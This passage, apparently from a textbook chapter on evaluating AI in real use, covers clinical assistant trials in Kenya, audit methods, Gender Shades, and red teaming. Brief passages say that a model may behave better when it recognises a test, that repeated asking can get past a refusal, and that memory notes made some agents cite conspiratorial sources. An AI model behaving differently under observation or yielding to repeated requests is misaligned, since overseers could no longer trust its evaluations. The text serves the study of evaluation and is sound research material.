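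Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the study to show what a company would miss if it relied on tests of AI capability. The tests might lead it to expect a gain in productivity, and only observation would reveal the extra work and fragmented attention. This is a fair use of the study, but the study does not show that AI intensifies work in general. Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, and the company might have become busier for other reasons, such as a deadline or fear of redundancies. Employees of a technology company with wide access to AI may also be unusually keen to try it.

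The evidence is stronger on how the extra work came about. Ye says that she and Ranganathan started without a hypothesis about whether AI reduces work, and that the pattern emerged as she watched and talked to people. A tool that makes starting a task effortless could plausibly lead someone to start one at lunch. Whether the extra work leads to burnout is a separate question. Ye warns that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgment, but an eight-month study of one firm could not establish how often this happens.

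### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, had a more favourable experience. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda built an assistant called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. A green mark meant no concerns, a yellow one offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore, and a red one had to be acknowledged before the clinician could continue.

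*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Penda gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. To get the tool working, Penda staff also shadowed clinicians at every clinic in the first month, and found that the assistant was often too slow to be useful. Tests before the launch had missed this because far fewer people were using the system at once. Penda then rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average.

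Penda's staff also found that some clinicians departed from the official procedure by writing up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so a warning about the prescription came too late. Improving the model's medical knowledge could not have solved this. Penda coached the clinicians to write notes during the visit.

Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning from the software still unresolved. For clinicians without the assistant, the software ran silently in the background, so Penda could count the warnings they would have received. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which suggested that the assistant was making no difference. The software's records did not show whether clinicians had failed to see the warnings, seen but not read them, or read them and disagreed. After Penda improved the software, appointed colleagues as coaches and told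 clinicians how they ranked against their peers, the rate fell to 20% in the group with the assistant and stayed at 40% in the other.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the rollout after the assistant had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the warnings, because the software at that stage neither displayed red warnings reliably nor recorded whether anyone had acknowledged them.

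In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later randomised trial at Penda that measured whether patients got better. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and this time nobody added incentives to use the assistant. The main outcome was expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

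| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Physicians' view of the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high with AI, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times |
| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better about a week later with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
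| Was the difference in health significant? | No | No |
| Median length of visit | 16.4 minutes with AI, 13.0 without | 11 minutes in both groups |

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a republished NPR story, reported that treatment failures in the trial were 23% lower with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, and the decrease appears only after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians. This adjustment can reverse a small difference when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others, so a high failure rate there would have made the AI group look worse. The adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit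 is unlikely but a small one is quite possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Both studies give solid evidence that clinicians wrote better notes with the assistant, but the evidence for better care is weaker. In the first study, the physicians did not know which notes came from clinicians with the assistant. But they judged the care from the notes, and the assistant encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of that study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. Some of the apparent improvement in care may have come from clinicians describing it better. The trial's results support this suspicion, since the assistant made no clear difference to the correct use of antibiotics or the treatment of high blood pressure. However, spending on antibiotics fell by an estimated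 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model.

An observer could help explain why clinicians in the trial often did not fully follow the assistant's advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel thought their decisions justified just 28.4% of the time. The clinicians may have been in a hurry, or may have known that a patient couldn't afford the recommended test. Clinicians in the earlier study had complained that the assistant did not know which drugs were available locally and sometimes gave a red warning for an injection even when the patient could not keep medicine down. A panel reading the notes could easily miss reasons like these.

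Patients' views also have limits as evidence. In the earlier study, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those who had received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that judged the assistant by how many patients came back satisfied might reward unnecessary prescriptions.

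OpenAI funded the first study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. The trial had funding from the Gates Foundation, and most of its authors worked at research institutes and universities, though some came from Penda. The findings of the two studies are broadly similar on the notes and on the lack of a proven benefit to patients, so OpenAI's involvement does not seem to have determined the result.

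### What usage records leave unexplained

Usage records cover many more people than an observer could follow. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. An observer at one company could not have measured that gap, but the figures alone don't show where the extra work went.

Several explanations are plausible. The new code may have been waiting for review, or much of it may have been experiments that programmers would not have bothered with before. Some teams release software on a fixed schedule, so extra code would make each release larger. Researchers could test some of these explanations with further records, such as how long changes wait for review. But only the programmers could explain why they had started a project and then abandoned it, or whether they had ever meant to release it.

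The workplace study suggests one answer, since Ranganathan and Ye saw people take on tasks that nobody would have attempted before. If many programmers do the same, activity could rise much more than releases. This is only a guess about the programmers in the larger study, and checking it would require interviewing some of them. The interviews would need to include people whose activity rose but whose releases did not, because people with a finished product tend to give a happier account.

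### Interviews by AI and analysis of real conversations

Interviews are slow, and developers have begun to use AI to conduct them. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which its model Claude plans an interview, asks the questions and helps researchers analyse the answers. In a first test, it interviewed 1,250 professionals for about 10 to 15 minutes each about their use of AI. That is about thirty times as many people as Ranganathan and Ye interviewed, but the test involved no workplace visits. An AI interviewer can ask a nurse why she ignores the summaries only if she first mentions that she does.

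Anthropic can compare what people say with what they do, because it also analyses conversations with Claude. It does this with Clio, a system meant to protect users' privacy (Tamkin et al., 2024). Claude summarises each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then describes each group, and the system discards groups that are too small. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations.

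In the interviews, 65% of people described AI's main role as working with them on a task and 35% as doing the task for them, but Anthropic's analysis of conversations found a much more even split, with 47% of tasks in the first category and 49% in the second. People may prefer to think they are more involved than they are. They may also rewrite Claude's drafts in another program, so the conversations would understate their involvement. The interviewees were also not the same people as the users in the conversations. Watching a few dozen people finish a piece of work would help decide between these explanations.

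Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations, so it will tend to miss rare events, which may include the most dangerous ones. Clio also can't show what happened after a conversation, such as whether a patient who asked about chest pain then called an ambulance.

A developer that studies its own users also has a conflict of interest. It chooses the questions and can withhold embarrassing answers. The conversations it studies come only from people who use its product, so those who gave up on it are missing. People may also be more polite about AI when an AI interviews them. Anthropic released the transcripts of its first set of interviews with the participants' consent, which lets outsiders check how it interpreted them, but it cannot do the same for millions of private conversations. A reasonable compromise would be to let independent researchers choose some of the questions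 that Clio is used to answer and publish the results whatever they are.

### What a few sites can show

Field studies usually cover few places, and researchers need permission to enter them. A company whose AI project is going badly may refuse, so published studies probably overrepresent organisations that are confident or well run. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and already audited its clinicians' work. Agweyu and colleagues think this may have left less room for improvement than elsewhere. But a clinic with worse internet and no coaches might benefit less from the assistant.

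Schwartz and Waters, whose FRAME programme aims to study AI in use on a larger scale, complain that local studies rarely collect their findings in the same form, which makes it hard to tell whether two sites have the same problem. For example, the Thai and Kenyan studies both report delays, but one measures them by the number of patients screened by mid-morning and the other by the seconds before an answer appears. A common list of things to record would help, as long as observers could also note things that weren't on it.

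People also change their behaviour when someone is watching, but this does not always weaken a finding. Nurses in the Thai clinics had reason to take more care over their photographs with researchers in the room, so the system might have rejected even more images on an ordinary day. The likely direction of the effect is less clear at the technology company, where employees might have worked harder to impress Ye or taken a longer lunch break than usual.

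Observation is most seriously limited in what it can show about cause. Without a comparison group, an observer who sees work intensify after AI is introduced can't rule out that it would have intensified anyway. Penda could make a stronger claim about its clinicians' notes because access to the assistant was randomized.

Defenders of field research reply that a single case can reveal how a result comes about, even if it can't show how often this happens. In Thailand, dim light spoiled a photograph, the software rejected it, and the patient had to travel to another clinic. This one case is enough to show that the problem can happen, and people can then easily look for it elsewhere by checking the lighting and counting rejected images.

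The reply is convincing when someone can check each step, as in Thailand, and less so when the steps depend on what people say about their own motives. A case from Penda falls in between. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The assistant pointed out his fast heart rate and told her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri is sure she would have sent him home without the warning. She may be right, but nobody can check. The trial was far too small to detect a benefit to so few children. The trial also can't rule out that a misleading warning on another day drew a clinician's attention away from a child who needed it.

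## Testing systems from outside: paired audits, user-led audits and red teaming

Researchers need an organisation's permission to watch its staff at work, and an organisation that treats some people unfairly has good reason to refuse. Social scientists found a way around this in the 1960s and 1970s, after new American laws banned racial discrimination in housing and employment. They sent people to pose as ordinary customers and compared how each was treated. The same idea works on an AI system, because anyone who can use it can test it without knowing how it works inside.

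### Paired testers in housing and hiring

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development has measured discrimination in this way about once a decade since the late 1970s. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports on the fourth national study. The researchers picked recently advertised homes at random and sent two trained testers, one white and the other black, Hispanic or Asian, to ask about each home. The testers were of the same sex and similar age, and both claimed finances that clearly qualified them for the home. Each separately recorded what the agent told and showed them. The researchers ran more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas.

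In one test, an agent showed the white tester a two-bedroom and a one-bedroom apartment, then told the Hispanic tester, who arrived two hours later, that nothing was available. Other customers could have taken both apartments in the meantime. To allow for such chance differences, Turner and colleagues take the share of tests that favoured the white tester and subtract the share that favoured the minority tester. If the white tester hears about more homes in 30% of tests and the minority tester does in 20%, the estimate of discrimination is 10 percentage points, because chance differences should favour each tester about equally often. This estimate may be too low, because some agents may prefer minority customers, and subtracting those tests cancels out an equal number in which agents preferred white ones.

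Agents mentioned 11.4% fewer available homes to black renters than to equally qualified white renters, and showed black renters 4.2% fewer. For black buyers, the gaps were 17.0% and 17.7%. Agents did not treat Hispanic buyers significantly differently from white buyers. Agents rarely refused to meet anyone, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the difference.

The tests ended with the viewing, so they could not detect discrimination in applications or mortgages. The testers also had better finances than many real minority applicants, who may face worse treatment. Pitingolo and Ross (2015) note in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012* that researchers have long debated how much such tests understate discrimination.

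In hiring audits, researchers often send employers CVs instead of human testers. They write equivalent CVs, give them names that suggest different races, such as Emily and Lakisha, and randomly choose which employer receives which. Two human testers always differ in more than race, and one who expects prejudice may act differently without realising it. CVs avoid both problems, so they provide stronger causal evidence, but only about the employer's first reply.

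### Carrying the method over to algorithms

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known proposal to test software in this way. It opens with SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines built and that travel agents used to book flights on many airlines. Employees noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and they adjusted the ranking to favour American. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the airline had built the system for this advantage. In 1984 regulators required operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

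Sandvig and colleagues doubt that disclosure would be enough for a modern platform. Its code is too complicated to understand by reading, and its behaviour also depends on the data it receives. They set out five ways to audit an algorithm:

| Design | What the researchers do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, and the code alone may not reveal its behaviour |
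| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they did and saw, or collect their results with consent | People misremember, and the researchers control nothing |
| Scraping audit | Send many automated requests and save the results | It may break the site's terms or the law |
| Sock puppet audit | Have software pose as users who differ in a chosen trait | It carries the same legal risk and feeds false data into the system |
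| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to act as the testers | It can be expensive |

A sock puppet audit is closest to the housing tests. For the health chatbot, researchers could invent a man and a woman who describe the same chest pain in the same words. They could repeat the conversation several hundred times and compare how often the chatbot recommends an ambulance to each. Interpreting the result would be harder than in housing, where an agent has no legitimate reason to consider race. A patient's age or sex can be medically relevant, so the auditors would need doctors to decide beforehand which differences are justified.

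In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourcing the most promising audit design, largely for legal reasons. Researchers who used automated requests risked breaking an American law against unauthorised computer access, and a lawyer had told one member of the team that such scraping was almost certainly illegal. Paying a person to make the same requests seemed much safer, a distinction the team found absurd.

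They also expected more opposition than housing researchers had met. A housing study estimates discrimination across a whole market, not by any particular landlord. An audit of a search engine is usually an audit of Google, which then had up to 98% of the market in some countries and could afford to fight back.

### Gender Shades and its aftermath

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women. They made up only 4.4% of the people in one US government set, although its makers had aimed for geographical diversity. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined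 the skin types. They ran the test in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| People in the photographs | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Some of the gap might have come from the photographs, because those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were consistent and included many lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and no one else. Skin colour may still not be the whole cause, since the software could have been reacting to face shapes or hairstyles that were rare in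 its training data.

*Gender Shades* was also a benchmark, because it had a fixed set of photographs and a scoring rule. It was an audit because independent researchers used it to test whether three named companies' products were roughly equally accurate for every group. Microsoft's product had an overall accuracy of about 94%, which on its own would have made it look ready for general use.

Buolamwini repeated the test with Deborah Raji in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions of their software. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The researchers had not given the companies the test set, so the companies probably had not just trained their software on it. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered,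 misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women, respectively.

This suggests that naming companies puts pressure on them to improve. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse starting point. The named companies may also have been working on new versions already.

The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that IBM later stopped producing facial recognition software and that Microsoft announced the end of its gender classification. Buolamwini founded the organisation, so it has an interest in the audit's reputation. The organisation does acknowledge that the companies' limits on sales to police followed the murder of George Floyd and growing opposition to such surveillance, so the audit was only one of the causes.

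More accurate software did not satisfy everyone, and measuring accuracy cannot settle whether police should use facial recognition at all. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes critics who opposed any police use, especially in minority neighbourhoods. They thought fixing the error rates could make matters worse by making surveillance more effective. The *Gender Shades* team also warned that even flawless software could be abused.

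### A sentence in an AI agent's memory

Many chatbots now store facts about their users and draw on them in later conversations. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested whether these memories change which sources AI agents cite about the 2026 US midterm elections. The experiment used six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5).

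Hagar chose five questions, such as which party would win the Senate and whether fraud was likely to play a role. For each question, the agent's search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre and three from the right, according to a published media bias rating. The tenth promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agent saw each article's title, web address and opening words, and could open the full text.

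In the control condition, the agent had no memory of the user. In nine others, it received a short note just before the question, with no instruction about how to use it. One note said the user was a Republican, another said the user was a Democrat, and three said the user liked a particular publisher. Two gave the user's occupation, either college professor or real estate broker, each associated with a different party. Another said the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. The last, a placebo, said the user kept a houseplant on their desk. Each combination of six models, ten conditions and five questions was run ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials.

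A preference for a publisher had the largest effect, raising the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three cited sources by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 points for right-leaning ones. For GPT-6 Astra, a preference for a right-leaning publisher raised this chance from 24% to 78%. Without any memory, the Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so a preference mostly moved the publisher up the list. The OpenAI models cited only about three, and a preference often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out.

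For political balance, Hagar scored the first three sources in each answer:

balance = (right-leaning sources − left-leaning sources) / number of sources

Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one raises this score by two thirds of a point. The Republican note raised it by 0.125 on average, equivalent to about one such replacement in every five answers. The note about distrust had a similar effect. The Democrat note moved the score slightly to the left, but not significantly. All six models already leaned left without any memory, so there may have been less room to move further in that direction. The occupation and houseplant notes had no clear effect, so merely having a memory does not explain the results.

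The note about distrust also made agents cite the false or conspiratorial articles 6.3 percentage points more often on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Opus 5.5 went from citing them in 24% of answers to 54%, Fable 5.1 went from 6% to 20%, and Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26% to 20%, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. Only the change for Opus 5.5 was significant on its own. An answer may also cite an article to correct it, and someone would have to read the answers to find out how often this happened. The note combined distrust of the media with suspicion about the election, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

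### What fixed search results make possible

An agent with a live search tool writes its own queries. If its memory identifies the user as a Republican, it might search in different words and get back more conservative websites. It would then cite more of them even if it did not favor them when choosing among the results. Search results also change from hour to hour, which could produce a difference unrelated to memory.

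Hagar ruled out both explanations by holding the articles constant. Each trial with a memory was paired with one that had the same model, question and order of articles but no memory, much like the paired testers in housing. Apart from the memory, only chance could make the answers differ, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

Hagar used a randomisation test to check whether chance could explain the results. If a memory made no difference, it wouldn't matter which answer in a pair was labelled "memory". The test randomly reassigned the labels within each pair 100,000 times and recalculated the average difference each time. For the preferred publishers, the recalculated difference was almost never as large as the real one. This is strong evidence that the memories caused the change in citations, at least under these conditions.

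But the test was artificial. A real search might never return the conspiratorial article, so the 54% is not the rate at which Opus 5.5 cites misinformation to people who distrust the media. Hagar also ran the models in open-source software, not in the ChatGPT or Claude apps. Real memories accumulate over many conversations, and a single sentence could have less influence among hundreds of others. But in a live search, a memory could influence the query as well as the choice of sources, which could increase the total effect.

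The audit also doesn't establish whether the behaviour is a fault. Someone who likes a newspaper may be glad to see it cited first, but less glad to learn that the chatbot chose sources by guessing the user's politics. A similar test for the health service could add "The user distrusts vaccines" to the chatbot's memory and keep the set of medical articles the same. It would be much easier to agree on what counts as a fault in that test, because a patient's distrust should not make the chatbot rely on false information about vaccines.

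### The same model through two doors

Evaluators usually run benchmarks through an API, which lets a program send requests directly to a model. Most people instead use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues compared these two forms of access for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in.

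They took 401 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks BBQ, which tests for social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several areas of safety. They asked each question three times through each route, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 answers within a week. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
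| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between the two routes were small. They were statistically significant on SafetyBench, where they changed direction when search was on, but not on BBQ. An evaluator who tested only the API without search would have overestimated the website's accuracy on both benchmarks.

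A model can give different answers to the same question, so Encarnación and colleagues also measured how often answers from the same route disagreed. On BBQ without search, two API answers disagreed 8.9% of the time, and two website answers disagreed 10.0% of the time. An API answer and a website answer disagreed 13.0% of the time. Most of the disagreement between routes therefore reflected ordinary variation between repeated answers, and using different routes added a few percentage points.

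The sources differed far more. Only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's and the website's answers. Some of this difference is probably also chance, since either route may cite different pages on another day. Without search, 39.1% of the API's answers to SafetyBench gave only the chosen option, without an explanation, compared with 1.5% of the website's. A benchmark that scores only the chosen option would give an answer the same score with or without an explanation, but a patient would read the explanation and perhaps follow the links.

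The model refused to answer only six times, on four questions, and mostly in one of three attempts. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if people can get past it by asking again. The principle is sound, but six refusals on multiple-choice questions about social bias are weak evidence of how the model handles dangerous requests.

The study covers one model from one company, and it can't show why the routes differ, because the website's instructions, filters and search tool all changed together. Encarnación and colleagues gave up the control that let Hagar isolate a cause, because they tested the real product and Hagar did not. Tests through the API are a cheap way to compare models or look for faults. But to support a claim about what patients will see, researchers need to put at least a sample of questions through the product that patients use, with its usual search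 settings and several attempts at each question.

### Users as auditors

Experts have to decide what to test, and they can overlook a harm that nobody on the team has experienced. *Gender Shades* could find differences by sex and skin type because its photographs were labelled for both, but it could not have found a problem with wheelchairs or headscarves, which were not labelled.

Users sometimes find such problems by accident, and in 2021 Shen, DeVos, Eslami and Holstein called these users "everyday auditors". Geiger and colleagues recount a case in which a widely shared tweet showed that Twitter's software for cropping pictures tended to cut out black faces. Twitter then held a competition to audit the software. Entrants found similar biases against elderly, disabled and heavy people, and against Arabic script, which an expert testing for racial bias would have had little reason to try.

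User reports, however, reveal some faults more reliably than others. People notice a badly cropped photograph at once, but a patient can't easily tell that a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose. Someone with many followers can draw wide attention to a rare fault, while a common one may go unreported if it mainly affects people who seldom post online or don't want to discuss their health. Complaints also can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many users had no problem.

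Unfair treatment can be especially hard to detect when people see only their own results. The Hispanic tester who was told that no apartments were available would have had no reason to doubt it without the white tester's notes. Users can compare results themselves, as when two people ask a chatbot the same question and post both answers. But they may differ in location, settings and past conversations as well as in the trait they suspect of changing the answer, and people are more likely to post a striking contrast than two identical replies.

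Surveying a sample of users is more systematic, but Sandvig and colleagues point out that in some surveys up to half of people's answers about their own behaviour are wrong. Software that saves what users see, with their consent, would avoid much of this error.

User reports are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. If a patient complains that the health chatbot gives shorter answers in Polish, the service can send it the same hundred questions in Polish and English and compare the replies. The test would show whether the patient was right, but the service might never have thought to run it without the complaint.

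### Red teaming and the dispute over its worth

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. The name comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. The organisers decide what counts as a failure, such as a health chatbot recommending a dangerous dose. Testers then use the system as a hostile, careless or confused user might, and adapt as they learn how it responds. Someone else checks each apparent failure and tries to reproduce it. After the developer changes the system, the testers can try again.

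A reproducible failure shows that a system can fail, but not how often. Suppose testers get 12 dangerous answers in 400 conversations with a medical chatbot. That 3% is not the risk to patients, because the testers chose conversations they expected to go wrong. The rate for patients could be far lower, or higher if patients run into problems the testers didn't think of. The count also depends on the testers' skill, and a more skilled team might have found 40 failures in the same chatbot.

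A red team's failure to find any problems is just as hard to interpret. It doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate, as a random sample of transcripts with no failures would, because the team's attempts are not a random sample.

Automated searches for difficult cases have the same limitation. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, all now outdated, against behaviour rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model wrote prompts for each rule and searched for ones that tested the rule well. The researchers then selected 20 per rule so that some would produce violations and others would not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on these prompts, but that figure depends on the selection and is weak evidence of how often the model follows the rules in ordinary conversations.

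Some of the failures were also questionable. One of OpenAI's rules required models to respond to an emergency with a disclaimer and generic advice. The AI judges decided that several models broke this rule because they explained how to perform CPR, which might save a life. A red team that applies a badly worded rule will find failures that the developer should not fix.

Defenders of red teaming can reply that frequency hardly matters for the worst harms. Someone who wants to misuse a system needs only one method that works, and a developer would want to know about it even if no ordinary user would ever find it. Because red teamers can adapt to the system's answers instead of working through a benchmark's fixed questions, they can also find kinds of failure that nobody had written a test for.

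The main objection is that results are hard to compare. A company may report that its new model failed less often than the old one, but the team testing the new model may have had less time, less skill or a narrower task. A developer could also block the exact prompts that worked without fixing the underlying weakness. A developer that chooses the testers and sets their limits can keep them away from its riskiest features. Something similar happened when HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, hired a firm to audit its product. According to Geiger and colleagues, the firm found no bias, but HireVue had not let it examine the most controversial features, including the analysis of applicants' faces.

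Raji co-wrote both the 2021 paper that recommended adversarial testing and the 2025 paper that found red teaming too unsystematic. The two positions are compatible because red teaming can be good at finding faults even if it is poor evidence that few remain. Developers use it well when they fix the faults it finds, but not when they cite a week with few findings as proof of safety.

To learn more about a failure, researchers could take the conversation in which the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and repeat it a hundred times, then change one detail, such as the patient's age, and repeat the test. This would show how reliably the failure occurs and whether age affects it. To learn how many patients are at risk, they would still need to know how often such conversations happen. This is a reason to combine red teaming with tests by ordinary users, as the US standards agency NIST did in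 a pilot.

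## Auditing developers and their evidence

Outsiders can test what a chatbot tells patients, but they usually can't see whether the company behind it investigates complaints or checks an update before releasing it. To find out, an auditor has to examine the company as well as its product. AI auditors have borrowed from accountants and from the engineers who certify aircraft and medical devices, both of whom have long experience of such examinations.

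### What accountants look for

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are right. The opinion is useful because the auditor has no stake in the company, and the managers and auditor must follow the same accounting rules, which neither wrote. The auditor also needs enough good evidence. For example, a letter from the bank is better evidence of a company's balance than the company's own spreadsheet.

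Financial auditors look for material errors, meaning those large enough to change a decision by someone who relies on the accounts, rather than for every mistake. They also state how sure they are. A full audit gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material error. A cheaper review gives only "limited assurance", which means the accountant reports finding nothing to suggest such an error.

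To decide how much to check, auditors often use a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

Suppose the health service requires the chatbot's maker to investigate complaints within a week, and would consider it material if more than 3% were late. The auditor guesses an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%. To keep the audit risk at 5%, the detection risk can be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. A random sample of 69 complaints with none late would be enough, because a true rate of 3% would produce such a sample about 12% of the time. If the auditor did not rely at all on the company's own checks, the sample would need to be 92 complaints.

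The 80% and the 50% are judgments, so the result is less precise than it looks. Accountants can base such judgments on decades of audits of similar companies, but nobody has a comparable record for AI developers.

### What safety engineers look for

Safety engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to anticipate how a product could fail. They go through the parts of a system and ask how each might fail, what would happen next and how to prevent it. For example, the summary that the health chatbot writes for the nurse might leave out a penicillin allergy. The harm could be severe, and the nurse would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing, so that failure would deserve attention before a slow reply.

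Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed using this analysis on AI products. As far as they knew, nobody had yet applied it to the ethical risks of such products.

A system can fail even when each part works on its own. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) gives the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not learned how to counter its errors. Aerospace audits normally guard against this by using independent auditors, following a traceable process set by a standard, and testing at the level where the fault would occur. By that last rule, a test of the model alone is no evidence that the nurse will see the allergy.

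### Where the comparison is weak

AI auditors often have only a principle such as "fairness" to audit against, whereas accountants can look up a specific rule for recording a lease. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public and private initiatives that had issued such principles. If a model makes more mistakes for one group than another, engineers will reasonably ask how small the gap has to be. Safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk in advance, but nobody has done this for most questions about fairness.

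AI products also change faster than aeroplanes. A developer may replace its model a month after the audit, a problem that financial auditors avoid because accounts cover a year that is already over. Even a small change can matter, because everything a model learns is mixed together and engineers can't easily improve one behaviour without affecting others. Auditors of a chatbot therefore need to name the version they audited and specify which changes would require a new audit.

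Claims about the future are the hardest to audit. An auditor can check whether a company had £2 million in the bank on 31 December, but the claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe depends on situations that haven't occurred. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it would in use.

The older professions have also had failures. Raji and colleagues mention critics who say that governance based on listing risks did not anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

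### An internal audit, stage by stage

Raji and colleagues designed their procedure for a company's own staff to use before releasing a product. They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy and two clients. One client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants software to screen for child abuse.

The auditors begin by **scoping** the product. They ask what it is for, whom it could affect and whether it fits the company's stated principles, but examine little of the software. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part, since developers may not notice their own assumptions. The photo booth seems harmless at this point because the worst result is an unhappy customer, but a mistake with the screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

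The next stage is **mapping**, in which the auditors record who built what, start analysing possible failures and interview the people involved. They ask what the metrics leave out and which assumptions are built into them. For the screening tool, somebody has to make a value judgment about whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. An interviewer may discover that nobody made it and an engineer just kept the software's default setting. Even the photo booth, which looked simple, could fail people with autism or people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is less common.

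During **artifact collection**, the auditors gather the documents that the product team should have written. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which explains where the data came from. The auditors can demand or write any documents that are missing. The datasheet for the smile detector would show that only 22.1% of the people in its photographs were over 46.

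In the **testing** stage, the auditors try to trigger the failures they have listed. They might give the smile detector faces chosen to confuse it and run the screening tool on many kinds of families. They then rank each risk by likelihood and severity.

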